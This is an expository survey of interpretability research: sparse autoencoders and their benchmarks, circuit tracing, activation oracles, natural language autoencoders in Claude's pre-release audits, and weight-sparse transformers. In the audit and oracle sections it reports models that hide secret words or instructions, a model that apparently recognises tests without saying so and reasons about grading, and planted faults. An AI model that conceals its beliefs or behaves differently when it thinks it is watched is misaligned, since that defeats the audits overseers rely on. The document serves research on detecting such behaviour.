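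Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, gave random weights to Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on the activations. In many settings, descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well as those for the trained models, particularly at the larger sizes. As a further control, the team gave a trained model fresh random numbers each time a token appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation, and the scores fell almost to chance.

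The text itself probably explains much of this, because a random network still responds fairly consistently to a given word, so a latent can be active only for "Tuesday" and get an accurate description. However, Heap and colleagues found that latents in the later layers of trained models responded to more varied tokens, which suggests more abstract features, whereas those in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The autoencoders had therefore picked up something the models learned in training, but the usual score did not measure it.

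In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In their mildest control, each latent's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of editing facts in the model, they scored 0.73 and ordinary ones scored 0.72.

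This result is less damning than it sounds, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. At that limit, training can still choose a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Gemma 2 2B, the main model tested, has more than 2,000 dimensions at each layer. Two random directions in such a space are almost at right angles, so the autoencoders had plenty of room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the autoencoders reproduced 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for ordinary ones, and the editing score fell to about 0.6. The controls show that the benchmarks are too lenient, but also that learning the directions improves the results.

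Their test on artificial data is stronger evidence of a problem, because the right answers were known. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions and made some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three found only 7% to 9% of the features. The top-k type, which OpenAI had used on GPT-4, found 43%. Nearly all the features the autoencoders found were among the most common, so a rare but dangerous feature would be especially easy to miss.

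### Looking for unknown concepts

*Position* (2025) replies that the negative results come from tasks where people already know the concept they want. If they can collect examples of harmful prompts, they can train a probe to detect them. An autoencoder doesn't need such examples and may find concepts that nobody thought to look for. It might help an auditor discover an unexpected influence on a model's decisions, or a medical researcher find a new predictor of illness.

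In DeepMind's project, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The team looked at the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by learning punctuation. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the main test, and the corrections also helped the linear probe.

It is less clear that autoencoders find things other methods would miss. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for accidental patterns and poor-quality data. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that autoencoders kept looking promising until the team found a strong enough baseline to compare them with.

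Still, a tool for suggesting ideas can be useful without being very reliable. Anyone can check the question-mark theory by counting question marks, and a false lead wastes little time. It is much less useful for showing that something is absent. An auditor may find no latent for deception in a network that has learned to deceive, because the autoencoder could have missed the feature or left it in the reconstruction error.

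### Gemma Scope 2 and the position in 2026

Google DeepMind still released a much larger set of autoencoders in December 2025, though its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that basic research on them remained a lower priority. The set covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion weights, and includes transcoders. Some of the autoencoders have about a million latents.

McDougall and colleagues are now more interested in debugging strange behaviour and tracing computations across layers than in designing new autoencoders. They also trained some of the released autoencoders further to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. This addresses the problem OpenAI measured in GPT-4, where a reconstruction could be close to the original activations and still leave out something the model needed.

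Researchers still have no agreed way to tell a good autoencoder from a bad one. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests, and concluded that nobody should use two of them. At some settings, autoencoders scored lower on those two the longer they trained. Similar designs were hard to distinguish even with the most reliable measure, which used 113 datasets. For several measures, repeating the training with different random starting points changed which of four designs scored best. These results cast doubt on many reported improvements, because researchers often justify a new design by a small gain on these tests.

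Autoencoders that perform alike may not contain the same features, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), so it is hard to treat any one autoencoder's latents as the network's own list of concepts. Autoencoders also lack a check as strict as the one in matching decompilation. The closest check is to put the reconstruction back into the network, but a good result doesn't show that the latents are the right ones.

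When people can already name a concept and illustrate it with examples, a linear probe takes less compute than an autoencoder or transcoder and usually works better. Autoencoders and transcoders are more useful for suggesting what might cause behaviour that nobody can explain, as long as researchers then test the suggestion in another way.

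## Circuit tracing and model audits at Anthropic

In March 2025 Anthropic published a retrofit method for following a network's computation from one feature to the next. This helps explain how the network gets from a question to an answer, which a list of its features doesn't do. By 2026 Anthropic was also using a second retrofit, which describes activations in ordinary English, to examine new Claude models before release.

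### Tracing one answer

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tried the method on a small 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLPs, the small networks inside the transformer layers. Each transcoder feature reads the activations at one layer and stays at zero unless a weighted sum of them passes a threshold. It can then contribute to the imitation of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The imitation of the MLP in layer 3, for example, is

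ŷ₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃,

where a₁ lists the activity of the features in layer 1, and W₁₃ is the table of weights that carries their contribution to layer 3. Training reduces the squared error, added up over all the layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder had 10 million features for the small model and 30 million for Haiku. On average, 88 and 235 of them were active on each token.

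The team then built a *replacement model* by substituting the transcoder for the MLPs in the original network. For the small model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, but a replacement that disagrees this often is still a poor guide to the original.

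The researchers therefore correct the replacement model for one prompt. At each layer and token, they add an *error term*, the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values in the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the error terms guarantee this, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is right. The error terms resemble the machine code that game decompilers keep for functions they haven't yet matched, which lets the game run but doesn't explain those functions.

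The team draws an *attribution graph* from the corrected model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. The strength of an arrow is the activity of its source node multiplied by the weight connecting the two nodes. Since the researchers have frozen everything else, the input to a feature is the sum of its incoming arrows. If a token contributes 0.5, an earlier feature with activity 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2, and an error term contributes −0.3, the total is 1.4. Error terms have no incoming arrows, so a path cannot be traced back past them.

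The graph for even a short prompt can contain millions of arrows. An algorithm prunes the graph by keeping the nodes that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and leaves a graph that explains about four-fifths of the behaviour that the full graph explained. Researchers then sort the remaining features into groups by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried worked well enough.

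The finished graph is only a hypothesis, because the transcoder may compute the same result differently from the original network. To test it, the team changes a group of features in the original network and checks whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 did not match its activations. In its attribution graph, one path uses the numbers' rough sizes to estimate a total of about 92. Another uses only the last digits, through a feature that is active when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. Together, these paths lead to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

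The feature for "6 and 9" is a kind of entry in a lookup table, and simple algebra explains why the model needs such entries. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a weighted sum, so the two numbers contribute separately. If f(a, b) is the input when the numbers are a and b, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

A feature for "the sum is 5" that read the two numbers directly would add a score for each number and respond when the total passed a threshold. It would have to respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The scores for those two pairs add up to the same amount as the scores for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of these wrong pairs would pass the threshold too. A network therefore can't recognise sums in one step. It needs intermediate features that respond to particular combinations of numbers.

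Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Doing this to the features for "ends in 6" made the last-digit path collapse but left the rough-size path mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The experiments are good evidence for two separate paths, but they don't support every detail of the explanation.

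### What the graphs leave out

The method records what information moves between tokens, but not why it moves. When the small model had to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it correctly wrote "DAG". In the graph, "National" had almost no influence on this answer. The team suspects that it acted mainly through the attention patterns, which the method treats as given. The interventions also keep these patterns fixed, so they can't reveal this influence. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

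A graph can also get the mechanism wrong. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence that graphs assigned to one feature over another with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, high enough to make the graphs a useful source of hypotheses. But when they made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later and diverged considerably over the following layers.

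Some of the graph's simplicity comes from the transcoder itself. On a prompt about capitals, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged these repeated steps, which made the graph easier to read but hid a process that may have been real.

When Anthropic announced circuit tracing in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, it estimated that analysing a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. According to Knowledge Atlas, an unofficial digest of the research, only about 25% of prompts gave satisfying insight. If each attempt takes three hours, one satisfying explanation takes about twelve hours on average.

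That explanation covers only one prompt, whereas Olah wanted to understand mechanisms because they would also cover inputs nobody had tried. The team looked for connections between features that hold across all prompts, but many of the strongest joined features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. The approach worked better on the narrow subject of addition. For all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, most of the connections made sense and matched the account of 36 + 59.

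Other researchers can now check this work on models they can download. Anthropic released its circuit-tracing software in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, has published replications and extensions by five organisations, including Google DeepMind.

### Activation oracles

A cheaper approach is to train a language model to read another model's activations and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, did this with copies of the models they wanted to explain. An oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change its activation at each placeholder from h to

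h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where v is an activation from the model under study and ‖·‖ means length. The formula stretches or shrinks v to the length of h, so that activations from any layer arrive at a suitable strength.

The training set had about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about a model's instructions. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted the words just before or after the activations. Training took 10 hours of computing on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 hours for one with 70 billion, or $30 and $270 at a rental price of, say, $3 an hour. Anyone can then ask the oracle new questions without building a tool for each.

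The main tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a model followed a hidden instruction, which the oracle identified 59% of the time, compared with 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that doesn't use activations did better than the oracle. The best version of that method had the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is".

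Oracles are often wrong, and they usually answer even when the answer is a guess, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that an oracle provides no mechanistic explanation. It describes what an activation contains without showing how it produced that description, so the user must trust a second opaque network.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) addressed two common complaints about oracles, that they invent details and that their answers are too vague to check. They also tried to prevent oracles from scoring well by *text inversion*, working out the original text from the activations and answering from that text alone. An oracle that does this adds nothing for someone who can already read the text. The team split models' written reasoning in two and asked questions about the second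 half that were hard to answer from the words of the first. Together with three smaller changes, this raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where 0 is chance.

The improved oracles still invent details frequently. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight agree. On the secret-word test, using activations from a single token, an unfiltered oracle was right 46.6% of the time. With the filter, 94.3% of the answers kept were right, but only 19.4% of the questions got an answer, so the user gets a correct answer to about 18% of all the questions. The filter is reasonable for an investigator who wants leads, but it leaves too many questions unanswered to show that a model has no secrets.

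Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles mainly for open-ended questions, such as why a model changed its mind halfway through a problem. Oracles that they trained further on narrow tasks consistently did no better than simple linear probes. In many cases, a person could learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

### Reading Claude's activations before release

Activation oracles can learn only from questions whose answers are already known. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an autoencoder, developed at Anthropic, that doesn't need known answers. It turns an activation into a paragraph of English, rather than a list of features, and then turns the paragraph back into an activation.

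Two language models do the work, and both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to recover h. Training reduces the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, as it gets a higher reward for descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild h more accurately.

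This formula doesn't require z to be true, or even readable. The researchers kept it readable by first training both models on summaries of text, and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. The finished versions recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations at the one layer they cover.

Reconstruction is also a weaker test than it seems. The reconstructor is a copy of the original model's early and middle layers, so if the description quotes or closely paraphrases the original model's input, the reconstructor can process those words and produce a similar activation. A high score may therefore partly reflect text inversion, as with oracles.

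There is better evidence that some of the descriptions matter to the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Claude's activations. This worked about half the time, and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house".

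#### What the audits found

Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, which checked for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in other languages, such as Russian or Arabic. The descriptions suggested that slight, misleading cues had led Claude to fixate on the idea that the user's first language was not English. In the Russian example, one possible cue was the word "vodka", but the description mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and Claude still answered in Russian when the team changed it to "champagne".

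This led the team to training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. The discovery is the audit's clearest practical result, because anyone can check the data and engineers can correct it. However, it concerned how to train the model rather than whether to release it.

The team also used the tool to find cases where Claude seemed to believe that it was being tested but didn't say so. This could make an audit misleading, since a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would with real users. Nobody can observe the belief directly, so the team checked whether the measurement changed as expected. Signs of suspicion appeared more often in tests than in conversations with real users, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. In the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the tool showed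 the model thinking about how its answers would be graded during training, without saying so. These findings help Anthropic judge how far it can trust its other tests, but they don't reveal what the models would do when unobserved.

The descriptions include plausible but false statements. If a text is about a royal dynasty, for example, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. Because some claims were false, they checked their conclusions by other means, including attribution graphs, altered prompts and the training data.

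In a controlled test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents that could read the descriptions found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, sometimes without seeing the data that had caused the problem.

### Reading the weights themselves

Activations exist only while a network is running, so a tool that reads them depends on someone choosing the right inputs. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could work directly from a network's weights. In one test, Astra was given a prompt containing the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence.

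The experiments varied widely in what Astra could use, and Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, calls the presentation misleading for running them together. Some of the main ones, from Honnibal's summary, were:

| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Raw weights only | 4 of 4 correct |
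| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | Raw weights only | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | 172,000 | Raw weights and one recorded failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Pick out a language model trained to flatter | 270 million | Python programs | Failed |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Python programs and up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 correct |
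| Improve a language model's mathematics | 800 million | Python programs and up to 50 batches of practice problems | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

The games were easier to recognise than one would expect from the raw numbers, because the network's inputs corresponded to squares on a grid and carried labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to map which squares the first layer responded to most. In the map for Breakout, the player's position forms a horizontal line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. The repair of the car is stronger evidence. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, reports that the original network failed in all 256 attempts, whereas the edited one succeeded in all 1,024. This measurement is precise, but it covers only one edit to one network.

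The language models were a harder test, and the flattery experiment is the most relevant to audits. Astra tried four times to tell from the weights which model was prone to flattery, and failed each time. Once it could see attention patterns, it was right in all three attempts, but Maier points out that guessing would produce the same result one time in eight.

#### Repairing Qwen

The last experiment in the table used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Astra found an activation direction associated with these loops, then edited two layers to counteract it. The edit changed only 0.016% of the weights and cut the share of answers that reached the limit from 93% to 33%. The model could then finish problems it was already capable of solving. A similar attempt on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, had almost no effect.

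Researchers already had methods for this kind of repair. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit is a form of activation steering, and that the prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) got the same result with a standard optimisation method that changed an eighth as many weights and took a couple of minutes, compared with about eight hours for Astra. However, Barry started from Astra's solution, so he didn't have to spend time finding an approach. The experiment is most impressive as an example of an AI system carrying out a small interpretability project by itself, from diagnosis to a repair that others could measure.

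#### A laptop version

A less advanced model can also do the game-naming test. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, gave the same prompts to a free 17-gigabyte model. It named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout correctly, with stated confidence of 72% to 88%, and took 46 to 65 minutes for each. It was still working on the fourth game, Freeway, when he published.

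This makes one kind of explanation almost effortless, but pasting weights into a prompt won't work for large networks. At five tokens per number, the Breakout network takes about 86,000 tokens, while the small Qwen model's 800 million weights would take four billion. For anything larger than a toy network, an AI system has to write programs that analyse the weights, as Astra did, or use tools that read activations.

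Using AI systems to do the work of interpretability researchers is therefore likely to save more effort. In circuit tracing, people have to label features, group them and design interventions, and agents could take over much of this. Agents made software rewrites much faster partly because they could check their work against a test suite. Mathematics scores provided a similar check for the Qwen repair. There is usually no such check for an explanation of why a model deceives someone, so producing explanations with less effort could simply leave researchers with more claims to verify.

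### Amodei's target and the case against it

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers need to see inside models because outward behaviour can't settle whether a model is deceptive, since a deceptive model would try to behave well in tests. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal many kinds of fault, and bet strongly that it would exist within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worried that even this might be too late, because he thought extremely capable systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

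His evidence included the new work on circuits and an exercise in which one team secretly gave a model a fault and other teams looked for it. Several teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. He also admitted how much was missing. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025) that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour depends on countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and researchers likewise shouldn't expect to explain a model by starting from its neurons and circuits. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could explain them, Hendrycks and Hiscott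 reason, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

They also considered the field's record poor. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, performed one task. The parts they identified performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, by finding patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and then strengthening or weakening those patterns.

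The argument about size is a strong objection to a short explanation of a whole model, but circuit tracing explains only one answer at a time, using a graph of a few dozen nodes that a person can follow. That graph may not apply to the next prompt. The warning about unusual cases has held up better. In DeepMind's test on harmful prompts, the part of the activations that the autoencoder left out mattered most for unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Natural language autoencoders have a related weakness, since they tend to get the theme right but the details wrong.

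Hendrycks and Hiscott went too far in calling the returns "roughly nonexistent", at least by 2026. Finding faulty training data in the audit of a leading commercial model is a real but modest return. But the tool that found it supports their preference for working from the top down, since it describes a whole layer's activation at once and doesn't trace any mechanism. Attribution graphs helped check some of the tool's findings, and they may prove more useful for this than for explaining models from the ground up.

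Amodei's target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 looks out of reach on the published evidence. Researchers can measure detection rates only where they know the faults in advance, so nobody knows how many problems the tools have missed in real models. In tests with planted secret words, activation oracles missed more than half of the words unless the user accepted no answer to four questions in five. Natural language autoencoders helped agents find a planted fault, but they also produce false claims. Amodei's longer-term bet, with a deadline between 2030 and 2035, is easier to defend because language models can now do some of the reading that took people hours in 2025.

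## OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Circuit tracing needs a transcoder because a dense network's own neurons are too tangled to follow. In November 2025, a team at OpenAI instead trained language models whose neurons and weights a person could follow. The team forced nearly all the weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the circuits they found. Leo Gao, who led the project, was also the first author of the study that trained an autoencoder on GPT-4.

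### Forcing weights to zero

A transformer carries a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer, and each layer reads from the list and adds to it. Each position in the list is called a *channel*. In a dense model every neuron reads from every channel, so training can spread one concept over hundreds of channels and make each channel carry parts of many concepts. A neuron that reads from only a few channels can't use a concept stored that way, so sparse weights push the network to store each concept in a few channels.

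Training starts with a dense network. At each step, the algorithm updates every weight in the usual way, then keeps the largest values in each table of weights, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If a table contained 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6 and the limit was two nonzero weights, it would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.6. The next update applies to the zeros as well, so a removed connection can return if its weight grows large enough to displace another. The limit falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero.

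The team also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero in most parts of the network. They left one table dense, which records which token tends to follow which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has an obvious meaning, and the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs because the table stores them.

Most of the models had eight layers. OpenAI trained them only on Python code generated by versions of GPT-4, much of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

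### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a program. In one, it must put either ".add" or "+=" after a variable's name, depending on whether the program created the variable as a set or as a string. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the model that could still make the choice.

The algorithm attaches a switch to every *node*, which may be a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the main list. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data. The algorithm then adjusts the switches to reduce

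(loss on the task) + c × (number of nodes left on),

where c is a constant. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%, since e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86. The nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes are the circuit's *edges*, and the number of edges is the team's main measure of how readable a model is.

The researchers then picked three circuits that looked simple and analyzed them by hand, spending roughly a day on each. They removed leftover nodes and changed activations to test their account of what the remaining nodes did.

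### Closing a string

In Python, quoted text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it began with. The circuit that determines the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head copies the second neuron's result to the end of the string. The head uses a number called a *query* at the current token, and a *key* and a *value* at every earlier token. Each earlier token gets a share of the attention proportional to e^(query × key), and the head adds up the values, weighted by those shares. The key comes from the first neuron and the value from the second.

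As an example with invented numbers, suppose the query is 1 and the key is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at 20 other tokens. Since e⁶ is about 403 and e⁰ is 1, the opening quote gets 403/423, or about 95%, of the attention. If its value is +1, for a double quote, the head produces about +0.95 and the model closes the string with a double quote. If its value is −1, the head produces about −0.95 and the model closes the string with a single quote.

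The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 edges linking them to the rest of the network. The explanation uses nine of these and leaves the other 32 unexplained. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning across all the training data.

### Counting brackets

A second task is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it sits inside another list. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. One channel is active at each opening bracket, and an attention head averages it over all the tokens so far. If the average passes a threshold, a second head favours two closing brackets.

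The explanation implies that the model measures the density of opening brackets rather than counting them. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2 and a flat list with one has an average of 0.1, so the model gets both right. A nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens has an average of 0.1, so the model would mistake it for a flat one. A flat list after a comment containing a stray opening bracket might have two in 12 tokens, an average of 0.17, so the model would wrongly close it twice.

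Both attacks worked on the sparse model, so the explanation held for inputs nobody had tried, as Olah had hoped. This is better evidence than a pruned circuit's score on its own task, because lengthening the list fooled the complete model, with nothing switched off. Longer lists also fooled dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they use a similar average, though they could fail on long lists for another reason.

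The diagram omits a good deal. A later attention layer largely repeated the count, so the researchers deleted it and scaled up the first to compensate. The six channels they kept have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task to start from.

The researchers understood the third circuit less completely. It tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program creates the variable. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that place and copies the type forward.

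### Smaller circuits and the compute penalty

Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller on average than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary Python code. Switching off only a circuit's nodes badly damaged the sparse model's performance, which showed that the circuits were necessary for the tasks.

For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and easier to read but the predictions worse. At least over the range the team tested, making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions, because the network has more neurons and each needs fewer connections.

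Weight-sparse transformers take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as comparable dense models. GPT-4's autoencoder implied a compute penalty of only about tenfold, and researchers can study GPT-4 without incurring it.

Some of the penalty comes from hardware. AI chips get most of their speed from special circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so the chip must either process huge numbers of zeros or use its slower parts. Chips can skip zeros that follow a regular pattern of two in every four weights, but this at most doubles the speed.

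Better software and training methods could reduce the penalty. Many neurons in the sparse models never become active, which wastes computation, and the training algorithm still calculates updates for all the weights it then sets to zero. But Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips could not close the gap, because such chips would need extra space for wiring to send each weight to the right place. They conclude that nobody will be able to build interpretable frontier models this way.

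They also found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both the size limit and the compute cost as unsolved. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, although a sparse model might match it with fewer nonzero ones.

Gao, posting as leogao (2025), wrote on the AI Alignment Forum that his main hope was to scale the method up to a fully interpretable model of moderate size. He argued that understanding even a model at GPT-3's level could help greatly in developing a general theory of cognition. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked how the method would handle larger circuits, since a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues concede in their paper that explanations of complex behaviour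 would be enormous at this level of detail, and that people might need AI systems to make sense of them.

In a note titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train a new model a downside of the approach, but he accepts it because the resulting circuits are clean. He values sparse weights because they rule out the stray connections that superposition creates between unrelated features. He therefore sees a sparse model mainly as something to study and doesn't expect it to replace the models people use.

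### Bridges to a dense model

The OpenAI team also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside *bridges*, placed before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. A bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, but its latents are the channels of a second working model, so researchers can follow what happens to them in the next layer.

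Part of the training rewards accurate translation by the bridges, and the rest uses hybrid runs. In some runs, the dense model processes a text up to some layer, a bridge converts the activations, and the sparse model finishes the prediction. Others start in the sparse model and finish in the dense one. Training pushes these hybrids to match the original dense model's predictions. Choosing either model for each of L layers would give 2^L combinations, so the team trained only on those that switch once.

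The researchers then tested whether they could steer a four-layer dense model by changing one channel of its sparse partner. If the channel's activation is a for the real prompt and a′ for a prompt with the opposite answer, they add

s(a′ − a)r

to the dense model's activations. Here r is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel, and s is a strength between 0 and 1.

In the first test, the prompt opened a string with a double quotation mark. When the team changed the channel that records the type of mark, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. The second test used the line "return True", which is followed by a new line in Python, whereas "while True" needs a colon. Changing a channel that detects lines beginning with words such as "while" made a colon more likely, though the effect was weaker.

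Bridges turn a transparent design into a tool for retrofitting, since people could keep using the dense model and study the sparse one. The evidence so far is limited, because the team chose both channels by hand and used a tiny dense model. Successful steering also shows only that a direction affects the answer. The simple difference in means that *AxBench* tested can also steer a model, but it doesn't explain how the model computes anything.

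Sparse and dense models tend to have trouble predicting the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points. This is some indirect evidence that sparse and dense models work alike, though two programs can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

Training a bridged sparse model for a whole frontier model would take too much compute, so Gao and colleagues suggest training one only on a narrow, important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. OpenAI names two ways forward: extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models and making training more efficient.

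### Whether the circuits are faithful

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated OpenAI's work and found that pruning can produce a circuit the model doesn't use. Drori trained two-layer models on simple English stories and pruned them for three tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model, as OpenAI had found. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

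Drori then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task. In the real task, the model had to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" after a female name. The nonsense task replaced "he" with "is" and "she" with "when". Pruning still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, with only about 30 nodes. The real task needed about 10, so circuit size carries some information. But training would not have rewarded the nonsense rule, and the algorithm had in effect built a circuit for it by choosing what to switch off.

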